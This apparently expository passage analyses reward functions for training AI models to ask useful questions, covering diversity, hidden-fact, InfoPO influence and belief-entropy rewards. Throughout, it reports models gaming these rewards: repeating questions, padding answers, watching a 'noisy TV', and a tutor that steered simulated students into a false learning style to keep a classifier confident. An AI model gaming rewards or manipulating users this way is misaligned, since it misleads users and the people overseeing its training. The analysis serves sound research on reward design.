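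Even the better model came close to repeating itself. In a sample conversation, it asks "what do you do for fun?", hears that the user reads books, and then asks "what do you like to do in your life?" A reward for question words can't detect this repetition, and a simple count of new words would miss most of it. Saleh and colleagues later combined all five rewards, including a penalty for repeated words, to make the total harder to exploit. Users still rated the word-by-word method slightly below the model it started from, but they rated the whole-message method slightly above it.

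These were casual chats with no task to complete. The ratings measured how much people liked the conversation, and nobody tested whether the chatbots used the answers.

### Different words and different meanings

Interest in rewards for variety has returned because reinforcement learning often makes language models less varied. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 with GRPO, rewarding only quality. On a test of novelty, the average number of answers with different meanings fell from 2.95 to 2.31, but the share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 91.7% to 94.6%. A developer who measured only word sequences would have concluded that variety had increased.

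A reward can also increase variety of meaning while limiting variety of wording. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) describes conversations among several models with a reward for moving away from earlier meanings. Variety of meaning rose, but the supply of new words levelled off early, whereas it kept growing in conversations without the reward.

Li and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on human judgements of whether two answers mean the same. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer's diversity score is the share of the others that differ from it in meaning. If two of four answers make the same joke and the rest are different, the scores are 2/3, 2/3, 1 and 1. The reward is the diversity score multiplied by a quality score, so a novel answer of zero quality earns nothing. When the reward counted unusual word sequences instead, the model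 earned it by switching languages and adding reflections on its own answer. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the classifier gave 5.5 distinct answers on the novelty test, compared with 2.1 after ordinary GRPO, and scored higher on quality.

Rewarding embedding distance can also lead a model to repeat a few answers. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for the average embedding distance between its recommendations of a city to visit. Two cities came to dominate, because answers split between two distant clusters already have a high average distance.

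An assistant could do the same by alternating between the date and the favourite colour. If questions on different topics have a cosine of 0 and repeats of a topic have a cosine of 1, then among four alternating questions, four of the six pairs have a distance of 0.5 and the other two have a distance of 0, for an average of 0.33. Four different questions about the trip, with a cosine of 0.4 between each pair, have an average distance of only 0.30, so the repetitive set scores higher.

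Chen and colleagues instead use the determinant of a square table of similarities between all pairs of answers. This determinant is the squared volume that the answers' vectors span. It is 0 for the four alternating questions, because repeating a vector reduces the volume to 0, and about 0.48 for the four different questions. Using the determinant removes the incentive to alternate but not the incentive to change the subject, since a question about colour gives a larger volume than another question about the trip.

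Any text that changes the embedding also affects the determinant, whether or not the text helps. On mathematics problems with a reward only for correct answers, the model learned to add random text after a correct answer, and Chen and colleagues switched to a learned quality score. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) gives a general reason for such behaviour: variety is much easier to achieve than correctness, especially on hard problems. The paper caps the diversity reward and gives it only for correct solutions. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* applies a similar condition by comparing only rewrites that do their task.

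Most of these methods compare alternative answers to one prompt, so applying them to successive questions in a conversation is an extrapolation. The requirement that an answer be correct is also hard to apply to questions. Software can check a mathematical answer as soon as the model gives it, but a clarifying question has no correct version to compare against, and the earliest evidence of its worth is the reply.

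### Rewarding the answer instead

Judging a question by its reply avoids some of the mistakes that come from comparing it with earlier questions, because differently worded questions can elicit the same fact, and the same question can elicit a new fact when asked again. In *Modeling Explicit Concerning States for Reinforcement Learning in Visual Dialogue* (2021), for example, a model that describes pictures answers the generic question "what else?" with objects it has not yet mentioned.

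Huang and colleagues used the reply in their writing experiment, where the model could ask up to five questions to find out a hidden procedure and output specification. The tasks came from a collection to which 266 professionals in 25 fields, including medicine and law, contributed 519 templates. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 asked the questions, and GPT-4o wrote the documents.

If A(q_t) is the set of sentences that the simulator would use to answer question q_t, and H is the set of all hidden sentences, the reward for the question is

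r_t = 1 if A(q_t) ∩ H is not empty, and 0 otherwise

The symbol ∩ stands for the sentences the two sets share. A question about something already in the user's request earns no reward, even if its wording is original. A question about the user's favourite colour also earns none, unless the hidden text mentions it.

The trained model's checklist score can be compared with those of other questioners:

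| Model that asked the questions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 0.50 |
| Qwen, after imitating synthetic conversations | 0.46 |
| Qwen, after reinforcement learning | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o, after training on questions from real meetings | 0.57 |

Imitation did not help, but the reward did, mostly in fields other than technology. The trained Qwen model raised the score from 0.45 to 0.71 in the humanities but only from 0.48 to 0.53 in technology.

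Three annotators also compared 30 pairs of outputs from the trained model and o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. They preferred the trained model's questions in 62% of comparisons and o3-mini's in 20%. For outlines of the final document, the figures were 50% and 22%. The abstract reports the differences between these wins and losses when it states that annotators favoured the model "by 42% and 28%". The annotators' instructions were to prefer questions that inspire new ideas over those that clarify surface details, so their preference is weak evidence of whether a question obtained a missing fact. The comparison of outlines is more relevant because the annotators judged outlines partly on the hidden requirements.

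The checklist score is also tied to the reward, because the researchers derived the checklist from the output specification, which was part of the hidden text. The model therefore earned reward for drawing out text later used to score its output. This is reasonable for a user who cares about the format, but it makes the test a favourable case for the reward, which could perform much worse where the hidden text contains many facts that don't affect the result.

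### Gaps in the formula

The simulator can list only hidden sentences, so A(q_t) always lies inside H, and the reward depends only on whether the list is empty. An answer earns 1 whether it draws on ten hidden sentences or one. Five narrow questions can therefore earn 5, while a single question that obtains everything earns 1. This rewards the model for spreading its questions over all five turns even when one or two would do.

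The formula does not remove a sentence from H once the user has revealed it. The list A(q_t) depends on the current question and the hidden text but not on the conversation so far, so asking the same successful question five times also earns 5. Huang and colleagues describe no safeguard against this, although their training code may contain one. They note that their approach mainly optimises clarification within a single turn, which is consistent with a reward that does not depend on earlier turns.

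The results suggest that the trained model did not rely on repetition. Its documents improved with more rounds of questions and were best at five, whereas GPT-4o's stopped improving after three. Repeated questions would have added little to the later rounds. But a reward can contain a loophole that a model doesn't find in one training run, and models have exploited very similar loopholes elsewhere.

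In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model writes critiques of other models' answers and earns reward when its points match those of human critics. The first version of the reward measured how many of the human points the model covered, and the model learned to write far too many critiques. The next version also counted how many of the model's points were correct. Late in a long training run, the model began to repeat identical critiques. The reward for matching kept rising while the reward for the final result fell. The researchers then changed the scoring prompt to check for repeated arguments first.

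*VAGEN* (2025) reports that agents trained to reason about what they see kept repeating sentences that had earned high rewards, even where they did not fit. The remedy was to subtract 0.1 from the reward for reasoning that was both repetitive and incorrect. Requiring both makes sense for statements, because a repeated statement may still be true. It would not work for questions, because a second request for the date is as relevant as the first but elicits no new information.

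A model can also put several questions in one message. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found that models learned to stack questions and to phrase them as choices between options, because a reward model that predicts human preferences scored these patterns highly. This happened whether the model trained on single replies or whole conversations. Under Huang and colleagues' formula, stacking would raise the chance of earning the 1, since only one of the questions has to touch the hidden text, but it would not raise the reward any further.

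### Counting only new facts

The double payment is easy to remove. Let R_(t−1) be the set of hidden facts that the user has revealed before turn t, and reward only the additions:

r_t = |A(q_t) \ R_(t−1)|

Here A(q_t) contains facts instead of sentences, the backslash removes facts already in R_(t−1), and the vertical bars count those left. Over a conversation of N turns, the rewards add up to |R_N|, the number of different facts the user has revealed. This is a differential reward whose potential is the number of known facts. Without a discount, repetition and delay don't increase the total.

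The next table applies both formulas to the flight example. The hidden facts are the date, the airport and the favourite colour, and the assistant uses every answer correctly.

| Questions | Reward for any hidden fact | Reward for new facts | Chance of a correct booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| date, three times | 3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| date and airport in one message | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| date, then airport | 2 | 2 | 1 |
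| date, then colour | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| date, then airport, then colour | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Under the original formula, the assistant that repeats itself earns three times as much reward as the one that learns everything it needs in a single message. Counting new facts ranks these two correctly. But it scores the colour and the airport equally, although learning the colour leaves the chance of a correct booking at 1/2 and learning the airport raises it to 1. The assistant in the last row earns an extra point for a question that doesn't help with the booking. Counting bits would be worse, because the colour carries the most bits.

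A developer can give each fact a weight and reward the sum of the weights of newly revealed facts. With weights of 1 for the date and the airport and 0 for the colour, the conversation in the last row earns 2, the same as asking for the date and the airport alone. A small penalty per question would then favour the shorter conversation. However, someone must again know in advance which facts matter. Huang and colleagues largely avoided that problem because professionals had written the hidden procedures and specifications for the task. A user profile full of hobbies, opinions and past trips may include facts that are irrelevant to the task.

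The count also depends on how the developer divides the hidden text. "I need to leave on Tuesday. Monday is too early. Wednesday is too late" contains three sentences but settles only the departure day. With a reward per sentence, an assistant would be rewarded three times for learning it, and could earn more by asking about topics the profile covers at length than about topics that affect the booking.

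Some useful questions earn nothing under any of these formulas. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward does not properly assess sensible questions that fall outside the hidden text. If the simulated traveller's profile doesn't mention a wheelchair, a question about airport assistance always earns 0, and training steers the model away from a question that some real travellers need to be asked.

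## Rewards for changing the model's predictions: generic questions, long replies and irrelevant facts

A reward for newly revealed facts needs a list of those facts, so a question about anything missing from the list earns no reward. A reward based on how much a reply changes the model's own behaviour needs no list, so it also counts replies whose effects the developer didn't foresee. But a reply can change what the model does next without helping the user. Researchers studying curiosity in game-playing agents met a version of this problem long before anyone trained chat assistants this way.

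### Surprise and the noisy TV

Some games award points so rarely that an agent acting at random never scores. A common remedy is to add a reward for curiosity. A second network predicts what the agent will see after each action, and the agent earns more when the prediction is worse. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, wrote this reward as

r_t = −log p(φ(x_(t+1)) | x_t, a_t)

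Here x_t is the agent's observation, a_t is its action, and φ is a network that condenses the next image into a short list of numbers. The reward is 0 for an outcome to which the predictor gave a probability of 1, and 4.6 nats for one to which it gave a probability of 1/100.

The researchers trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, most of them Atari games, without showing them the game's score. In about three quarters of the Atari games, the better version of the agent scored more points than random play. Agents learned to avoid dying because death sent them back to the start of the game, which had become easy to predict after they had seen it so often.

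The method fails when part of the environment is random. Even a perfect predictor can't foresee a coin toss, so the reward for watching one never fades. The usual example is the noisy TV, a screen that shows a random picture whenever the agent presses a button. The agent keeps pressing the button, although the pictures don't help it do anything else.

Burda and colleagues built such a TV into a maze of nine rooms, where the only outcome reward was for reaching the last room. The agent never found that room without curiosity, but with curiosity and no TV it typically learned to reach it every time. Adding a TV whose channel the agent could change made learning drastically slower, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes watching the TV as a reward-hacking policy, because it maximises the reward without adding any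 valuable information.

An assistant rewarded for surprising answers could do the same by asking "What's the strangest thing that happened to you today?" The answer is different every time and almost impossible to predict.

One fix, from Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, was to have the agent predict the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network for each image it saw. Each image's correct output never changes, so the error falls as images become familiar, even if they appear in random order. *BAMDP Shaping* points out that this agent would eventually stop watching a TV that flips between a few pictures, but could watch forever if the TV kept showing new ones. Conversation is more like the second case because people rarely send the same message twice.

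Another fix is to reward learning progress. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) subtract the predictor's current error from the expected error of its previous version. The static on a noisy TV never becomes easier to predict, so watching it earns almost no reward. They still describe exploration around noisy TVs as an open problem, because most methods need either strong assumptions or a lot of data to tell noise from structure.

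An assistant has to do more than tell noise from structure, because some of the answers it needs are as unpredictable to it as noise. Training can't teach the model which day a new user wants to fly, so it has to ask. A learning-progress objective would stop rewarding that question as soon as the model knew which dates are common.

The date and the favourite colour are equally predictable but differ in relevance. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) warns that an agent that gathers information indiscriminately may spend its whole lifetime on irrelevant information.

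### How InfoPO scores a question

*InfoPO*, the method of Kong and colleagues, measures a reply's relevance by its effect on the model's next action. Even a reply that nobody could have predicted earns no reward if the model then does what it would have done anyway.

1. The model asks, the simulated user replies, and the model produces its next action. This can be a message or a tool call, which is an instruction to another program such as a booking system.
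2. The software feeds this recorded conversation back to the model and reads off the probability that the model gives to each token of the next action.
3. It replaces the user's reply with "No information found." and reads off the probabilities of the same tokens again.
4. It averages the differences between the logarithms of these probabilities and credits the result to the question.

As a formula,

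r_t = (1/L) Σ_k [log π(y_k | h_t, o_t, y_<k) − log π(y_k | h_t, ∅, y_<k)]

The next action consists of L tokens, y_1 to y_L, and y_<k denotes the tokens before y_k. The history h_t includes the question, o_t is the real reply, and ∅ is the placeholder. The probabilities π come from the model being trained, not from a frozen scorer.

Suppose the assistant asks for the date, the user says "Tuesday", and the assistant sends a ten-token search for Tuesday flights. The token "Tuesday" has a probability of 0.9 given the reply and 0.01 given the placeholder, while the probabilities of the other nine tokens are the same in both cases. The reward for the question is ln(90)/10, or about 0.45 nats per token. If the user had said "whenever" and the assistant had searched the whole week, as it would have without an answer, the reward would have been about 0.

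The calculation needs no extra conversations because it scores text the model has already written, but it made training take about 1.6 times as long on average.

*InfoPO* also gives little reward for a repeated question, which could earn its full reward each time under Huang and colleagues' formula. If the user has already said "Tuesday", removing a second "Tuesday" from the history leaves the first, so the next action hardly changes.

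Results agree with this on τ²-Bench, a test in which models handle customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Kong and colleagues labelled an action meaningless if it was, for example, a repeated question, an invalid tool call or a premature end to the conversation. Such actions earned an average reward of 0.017, compared with 0.380 for actions labelled good. But any valid, unrepeated tool call counted as good, and so did any non-empty message that repeated nothing, even an irrelevant question such as "What's your favourite colour?" The comparison is therefore good evidence that broken and repetitive actions earn little reward, but it doesn't show how much irrelevant ones earn.

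### The gate

*InfoPO* adds the information reward to an outcome reward. It first normalises each of them within the group of attempts at the same task, as GRPO does, and then combines the two:

advantage = outcome advantage + β · g · information advantage

g = 1 / (1 + exp(s/T))

The constant β sets the overall weight of information. The gate g depends on s, the standard deviation of the outcome rewards in the group, and on a constant T. When every attempt gets the same outcome, s is 0 and g is 1/2, its highest value. As outcomes spread out, g falls.

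The gate is meant for the situation described in the first section, where every attempt fails and the model learns nothing from the outcome reward. This happens often. Early in training, 76% of the 7-billion-parameter model's groups on τ²-Bench had identical outcomes, as did 31% on ColBench, a programming benchmark, and 38% on UserGym, a set of eight mostly conversational tasks.

How far the gate closes depends on T. On τ²-Bench, T was 0.05, so one success in five attempts gives g ≈ 0.0003, which practically switches off the information reward. On the other two benchmarks, T was 0.5. With that setting, if outcome rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gate in a group of five cannot fall below about 0.25, half its maximum.

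The gate also depends on how much the outcomes differ, not on whether the model needs information. If all five attempts succeed, s is 0 and the gate is as wide open as when all five fail. The model can already find out what it needs, yet the group's only training signal favours questions with more influential answers. This follows from the formula, but it would take a test to show how much it matters in practice.

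The table gives average scores over the three benchmarks for two small open models. These averages combine success rates with accumulated rewards, so they are only a rough summary.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.267 | 0.326 |
| Best competing reinforcement learning method | 0.410 | 0.416 |
| *InfoPO* | 0.455 | 0.481 |
| *InfoPO* with a fixed weight instead of the gate | 0.400 | 0.425 |
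| *InfoPO* without the outcome reward | 0.312 | 0.319 |

When trained on the information reward alone, one model improved a little and the other got slightly worse, so learning to ask questions with influential answers did not by itself teach the models to do the tasks. At least one underlying score must be a mistake, because Qwen2.5-7B is listed on ColBench as passing every test on 34.2% of tasks but only 28.5% of tests on average, which is impossible. Correcting this mistake would barely change the average score.

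Putting too much weight on information also hurts performance when the outcome reward is present. Performance was stable when the weight, β, was between 0.1 and 0.5, but fell substantially at 2.0. Kong and colleagues think the model then sought feedback at the expense of finishing the task.

### Generic questions and long replies

A model could exploit this reward by asking "Could you tell me more?" The user may answer at length, and a long answer is more likely to change the next message. Kong and colleagues looked for this on τ²-Bench. They counted a question as targeted if it asked for at least one detail from a predefined list for the task, such as an order number, and as generic if it was a broad opener that named no missing detail. They examined the 10% of turns with the highest information reward.

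| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the top turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among the top turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average reward for a targeted question | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Average reward for a generic question | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Correlation between response length and reward | 0.157 | 0.352 |
| Length-matched advantage of targeted questions | 0.319 | −0.055 |
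| Average number of turns | 10.4 | 13.5 |

If generic questions draw longer responses, and longer responses earn more reward regardless of content, comparing average rewards mixes the effect of question type with the effect of length. The researchers therefore matched questions by response length, pairing each targeted question with a generic one whose response was about as long. They then subtracted one reward from the other in each pair and averaged the differences.

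Suppose a targeted question earns a reward of 0.5 after a 20-word response and 0.6 after a 60-word response, while a generic question earns 0.2 and 0.3. At either length, the targeted question earns 0.3 more. But if nearly all the targeted questions drew 20-word responses and nearly all the generic ones drew 60-word responses, the average rewards would be about 0.5 and 0.3. Comparing those averages would understate the targeted questions' advantage by about a third.

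With the gate, the real figures resemble this example. Targeted questions score higher than generic ones by 0.156 in the plain averages and by 0.319 in the matched rewards, as we would expect if long responses had been raising the average reward for generic questions. Without the gate, targeted questions have no advantage in either comparison.

The shares of top turns are weaker evidence than the matched comparison because they also depend on how often the model asks each kind of question, and without the gate it asked many more generic questions.

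The information reward has the same formula in the two columns, but the model that both asks the questions and supplies the probabilities is different. The gate therefore reduces the pressure on the model to exploit the reward, but doesn't make the reward any harder to exploit.

The gate's ability to adapt may not explain all of that effect. If the fixed weight in the comparison was β, information always had at least twice as much weight without the gate as with it, and too much weight is known to hurt. A run with a small fixed weight would separate the effect of adapting from the effect of a lower weight.

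Whether the model trained without the gate was reward hacking depends on the definition. Averaged over the three kinds of customer service, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 11.7% of tasks before training, 13.5% after training without the gate and 17.7% after training with it. The ungated model had longer conversations and worse results than the gated one, which fits the broad sense of reward hacking but not Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because the model still did slightly better than before training.

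The test also leaves out questions that are specific but irrelevant. "What's your favourite colour?" isn't targeted, because the task doesn't need the answer, but it is too specific to be generic. Among the top turns, 29% with the gate and 37% without it were neither targeted nor generic. Many of these could be ordinary tool calls, and the published categories don't show how many were pointless questions.

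### What the theorems prove

Kong and colleagues support the reward with two theorems. One equates its average value with the mutual information between the user's reply and the model's next action, given the conversation so far:

E[r_t] = I(O_t; A_(t+1) | H_t)

The mutual information between the reply and the next action is the expected information gain introduced in the first section, with the action as the target. It is 0 if the reply makes no difference to the action, and it can't exceed the entropy of the reply.

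The proof compares the model's behaviour after the real reply with its behaviour averaged over every reply the user might have given. The software makes a different comparison, with "No information found." Take four equally likely days and a model that always searches for the day it hears. Averaged over replies, the model searches for Tuesday a quarter of the time, so the reward is ln 4, or 1.4 nats, which is exactly the entropy of the answer. After "No information found.", a sensible model would probably ask again. If it would search for Tuesday only one time in a hundred, the same exchange earns ln 100, or 4.6 nats. (Both figures are for the whole action. The proof leaves out the division by length, which is another difference from the reward in use.)

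The excess is easy to derive. Write π̄ for the model's behaviour averaged over replies and π_∅ for its behaviour after the placeholder. Then, for the whole action,

average reward = I(O_t; A_(t+1) | H_t) + KL(π̄ ‖ π_∅)

The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it is never negative. On average, the reward therefore exceeds the mutual information unless the model treats the placeholder exactly like a typical reply.

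The excess remains even when the reply carries no information. Suppose the assistant asks "Shall I go on?" and users always answer "Yes, please". The mutual information is 0 because the answer is known in advance. But the question still earns a reward, because the assistant goes on after "Yes, please" and probably does something else after "No information found."

Kong and colleagues tested whether the placeholder's wording matters by replacing it with another sentence, random tokens or a repeated filler token. The average score stayed between 0.19 and 0.22, with no statistically significant differences, which suggests that the wording matters little. The gap in the theory remains, because all of these placeholders represent a missing reply rather than an average over possible replies.

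Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, use nearly the same reward for models that look up documents, but claim less for it. Before dividing by length, the reward's expected value is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's behaviour with the retrieved text and without it. This result holds for their method as they apply it, but does not establish how much the model has learned.

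Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) object more broadly to measuring curiosity in a model's own output. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, they argue that a curious agent must predict how its environment will respond, because an agent can be uncertain about its own words for reasons unrelated to the world. *InfoPO* only partly avoids this objection. An outside reply causes the change it rewards, but the software measures that change in the model's words, and "Yes, please" shows that the size of the change may not match how much the reply tells the model. Rewarding better predictions about users would be no improvement for a developer who wants useful questions, though, since a model can learn to predict a user's favourite colour without learning which flight to book.

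The other theorem concerns success. If the user has one of M equally likely goals, and the model is to identify the right one with probability at least 1 − δ, then according to the theorem

E[Σ r_t] ≥ log M − h(δ) − δ log(M − 1)

where h(δ) is the entropy of an event with probability δ. In the flight example there are 8 possible trips, so a model that always books correctly needs at least ln 8, or 2.1 nats, and one that is right 90% of the time needs about 1.6.

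Even taken at face value, this bound makes information necessary but not sufficient for success. The favourite colour is one of sixteen, so it carries 2.8 nats. A model that asks for it and mentions it in the next message has more than enough information to satisfy the bound, but its chance of booking the right flight is still 1/8.

A model can also succeed with less information than the bound requires. Suppose the assistant asks for the date, then always asks for the airport, and then books. It asks the same airport question whatever the date is, so the mutual information between the date and the next action is 0. The booking depends on both answers, but by then the date is part of the history, so only the airport counts as new, adding ln 2, or 0.7 nats. The assistant books correctly every time with a total of 0.7 nats, although the theorem requires 2.1.

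The proof goes wrong in a step that discards the influence of earlier replies on later actions. A bound that kept this influence would hold, but it would no longer be a bound on *InfoPO*'s reward. In training, a good question can therefore earn little or nothing if the model uses the answer two turns later. The placeholder happens to reduce this problem. After "No information found.", the assistant might well ask for the date again, which makes the recorded airport question less likely and gives the date question some credit.

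### Repeating the answer

Because only the next action counts, the reward is higher for answers that the model mentions straight away. Chat assistants often begin a message by acknowledging what the user has just said, which can make an irrelevant question look informative. The next table gives an example with invented probabilities, treating each word as one token. The example is an inference from the formula, not something Kong and colleagues observed.

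| Question and reply | Next message | How many times likelier the message is with the reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date: "Tuesday" | "Which airport do you want to fly from?" | 2 | 0.09 |
| Date: "Tuesday" | "Tuesday, great. Which airport do you want to fly from?" | 50 | 0.39 |
| Colour: "Teal" | "Which day do you want to fly?" | 1 | 0 |
| Colour: "Teal" | "Teal, lovely! Which day do you want to fly?" | 500 | 0.69 |

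The colour question earns no reward if the assistant doesn't mention the answer afterwards. If the assistant repeats the answer, the colour question earns more than the date question does in either case, because the assistant might have guessed a weekday in a conversation about flights but would hardly ever have written "teal" unless the user had said it. The exchange doesn't help the user and gives them an extra message to read.

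*InfoPO* credits this reward to the question. The credit for the message that repeats the answer depends on the reply that follows it. So training would encourage questions whose answers the model already tends to repeat, but it wouldn't directly teach the model to repeat answers.

The outcome reward does little to prevent this. Asking about the colour doesn't spoil the booking, so attempts that include the question succeed about as often as attempts that don't. Unless extra turns are penalised or the conversation reaches its turn limit, asking the question doesn't change the outcome reward, and the gate can only reduce the incentive to ask it.

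A developer could instead compute the reward only when the next action is a tool call, since a flight search has no field for an irrelevant fact such as "teal". The results from τ²-Bench give this some support. Good tool calls depended on the preceding reply about five times as strongly as meaningless ones did (0.553 against 0.110), while for all actions together the ratio was less than three (0.275 against 0.098). But a question followed by another question would earn nothing, so the date question would again earn no reward whenever the assistant asked for the airport next.

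### Irrelevant text in search agents

Nobody has measured how often the repeated-answer problem occurs with users, but Guo and colleagues measured something close to it in search agents. After each search, their software computes how much more likely the model's next reasoning and query are when the model can attend to the retrieved text than when that text is blocked. They trained some models with this score as the reward, some with a reward for correct answers, and some with both. GPT-5.5 then judged whether the models' reasoning relied on the retrieved text, and the researchers separately counted runs that relied on passages supporting the right answer and runs that relied on irrelevant or misleading ones. The last column is F1, the measure of answer quality from the first section.

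| Model and reward | Relied on supporting text | Relied on irrelevant text | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, correct answers only | 18.6% | 12.4% | 0.336 |
| 3B, influence only | 43.8% | 31.7% | 0.393 |
| 3B, both | 55.2% | 10.6% | 0.456 |
| 7B, correct answers only | 21.9% | 11.3% | 0.372 |
| 7B, influence only | 48.5% | 28.9% | 0.430 |
| 7B, both | 60.7% | 9.1% | 0.504 |

On its own, the reward for influence more than doubled the models' reliance on irrelevant text, as we would expect from the formula. It also improved their answers compared with rewarding correct answers alone, whereas *InfoPO* without an outcome reward did worse than every competing reinforcement learning method. The source of the text may explain the difference. A search for the subject of a question mostly returns text about that subject, so being influenced by it usually helps, but a user will answer a question about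 anything, including things irrelevant to the task.

Combining the reward for influence with the reward for correct answers brought reliance on irrelevant text below its level under the reward for correct answers alone. But the combination doesn't always prevent this reliance. In another experiment with the 3B model, Guo and colleagues kept the reward for correct answers but computed the reward for influence only from passages that did not support the answer. Reliance on irrelevant text rose to 45.3%, and F1 was 0.345, hardly better than with no reward for influence. A reward for correct answers can favor useful influences when there are some, but here it couldn't make up for rewarding influence from the wrong passages.

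Guo and colleagues also tried measuring a text's influence on everything the model does afterwards, not just on its next action. This would credit answers that the model uses late, such as a date it needs only when booking. But F1 fell from 0.456 to 0.342. They attribute the drop to interference from later reasoning and searches, which makes it hard to tell which text deserves the credit.

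## Rewards for confidence, and which model does the scoring

A reward for influence is given for any reply that changes the model's next message. A reward based on beliefs about the user's goal is narrower, because small talk and rewording shouldn't affect those beliefs. The developer has to decide whether to score how sure a model is or how close it is to the truth, and whether the probabilities come from the model in training or from a separate scorer whose weights never change.

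### Being sure and being right

In the example of the tutor with two kinds of student, suppose a reply moves the classifier's belief from 50/50 to 95% on one type. The entropy of the belief falls from 0.69 nats to 0.20. A reward for lower entropy is therefore 0.49 whichever type the student really is, while the accuracy rewards depend on whether the classifier favors the right type.

| Belief after the reply | Fall in entropy | Change in accuracy | Change in log accuracy |
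|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on the right type | +0.49 | +0.45 | +0.64 |
| 95% on the wrong type | +0.49 | −0.45 | −2.30 |

A big practical advantage of the entropy reward is that developers don't need to know the right answer to compute it. They could compute it for real users, whose preferences are not recorded.

It also has some theoretical support. Suppose the classifier updates exactly by Bayes' rule and is calibrated, so that it is right in 90% of the cases where it reports 90%. Let b be its belief before the reply, b′ its belief afterwards, and u* the true type.

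1. Before the reply, the true type is u with probability b(u). The average of −log b(u*) is therefore Σ b(u) × (−log b(u)), which is the entropy H(b).
2. After the reply, the true type is u with probability b′(u), so the average of −log b′(u*) is H(b′).
3. Subtracting H(b′) from H(b) and averaging over the possible replies gives

E[log b′(u*) − log b(u*)] = H(b) − E[H(b′)]

The left side is the average reward for differential log accuracy. The right side is the average fall in entropy, which is the expected information gain. For example, if a reply identifies the student's type with 90% reliability, the entropy reward is 0.37 every time. The log accuracy reward is 0.59 90% of the time and −1.61 the other 10%, which also averages 0.37. With a perfect classifier, the entropy reward is arguably better, since it has the same average and less noise.

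The entropy and log-accuracy rewards differ on average when the classifier's probabilities are miscalibrated. If it assigns 90% probability to answers that are right only 60% of the time, the entropy reward is still 0.37, while the log-accuracy reward averages −0.29. A classifier can be overconfident on its own, or the model being trained can make it overconfident.

### Controlling behaviour

The second of these seems to have happened when Wan and colleagues trained their teacher on the entropy reward. The next table shows, for each type of student, how often Gemini judged that each version adapted better to the student than the baseline did.

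| Extra reward | Students who prefer stories | Students who prefer hands-on work | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.5% | 96% | 48.25% |
| Information gain (KL) | 66.5% | 81.5% | 74% |
| Accuracy | 66.5% | 59.5% | 63% |
| Differential accuracy | 94% | 56.5% | 75.25% |
| Differential log accuracy | 94.5% | 53.5% | 74% |

(Wan and colleagues have given more than one set of win rates for this experiment. In this set, the differential rewards do better on personalisation than the accuracy reward, which reverses the order given earlier.)

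The entropy teacher taught nearly everyone by hands-on activities. This suited half the students and failed the other half, so its average of 48% looks like no change.

In a sample conversation, the teacher asks how the student would like to learn, and the student asks for stories and games. The teacher answers "I actually prefer hands-on learning too" and proposes experiments. The simulated student then agrees that it learns best by doing things, and the rest of the lesson is about a playdough model of the circulation. By then the student's words support the wrong belief about how it learns, so even a careful classifier might have reached the same conclusion.

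Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and describe the teacher as trying to convince the classifier that the student belongs to one particular type. They partly blame the end-of-conversation reward, which was the same for both types. That makes sense, because the teacher could then steer every student towards one style to keep the classifier confident, without losing any reward at the end.

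A reward that ignores the true type leaves room for manipulation, but training doesn't always lead the teacher to exploit it. Information gain also ignores the true type, and from an even starting belief it equals the fall in entropy. The teacher trained on it still beat the baseline with both kinds of student. One difference is that the entropy reward depended on the level of confidence, so the teacher kept earning it for as long as the classifier stayed sure. A second training run might also have come out differently.

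A check on conversation quality would have missed the problem. Gemini rated the entropy teacher's conversations better than the baseline's in 64.75% of comparisons. It also rated them better than every other version's. Its instructions for judging quality mentioned clarity, enthusiasm and participation, but not the student's preferred way of learning.

### Leading questions

A booking assistant could get the same effect with a leading question. Suppose Monday and Tuesday are equally likely, and the assistant asks "You'd like the Monday flight, wouldn't you?" Suppose also that 90% of the people who want Monday agree, as do 80% of those who want Tuesday, because they don't want the bother of arguing. Agreement should raise the probability of Monday from 50% to 53%, an information gain of about 0.002 nats.

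A scorer that treats agreement as reliable evidence might raise its confidence to 95%, which would give an entropy reward of 0.49. Under log accuracy, the same scorer would give an average reward of −0.74 when users agreed, since nearly half of those users want Tuesday. So a reward that refers to the truth can discourage leading questions even when the scorer puts too much trust in the answers. An open question such as "Which day suits you?" would earn a higher reward.

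This works only if there is a truth for the reward to refer to and the assistant can't change it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies the general problem of an agent learning its goal while pursuing it, and defines two properties that the learning should have.

The weaker one is that the agent can't rig the outcome. Let h be a complete record of what the agent did and saw, and let e(h) be the average of the possible goals (each written as a reward function), weighted by the probabilities that the agent learns from h. The process is unriggable if

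Σ P(h | π) e(h) is the same for every policy π

In other words, the agent can't shift what it will learn on average by behaving differently. The stronger property is that the agent can't influence the outcome at all. A process is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world, which the agent's actions can uncover but not alter:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

Here R is a possible goal and μ is a possible state of the world. Any uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

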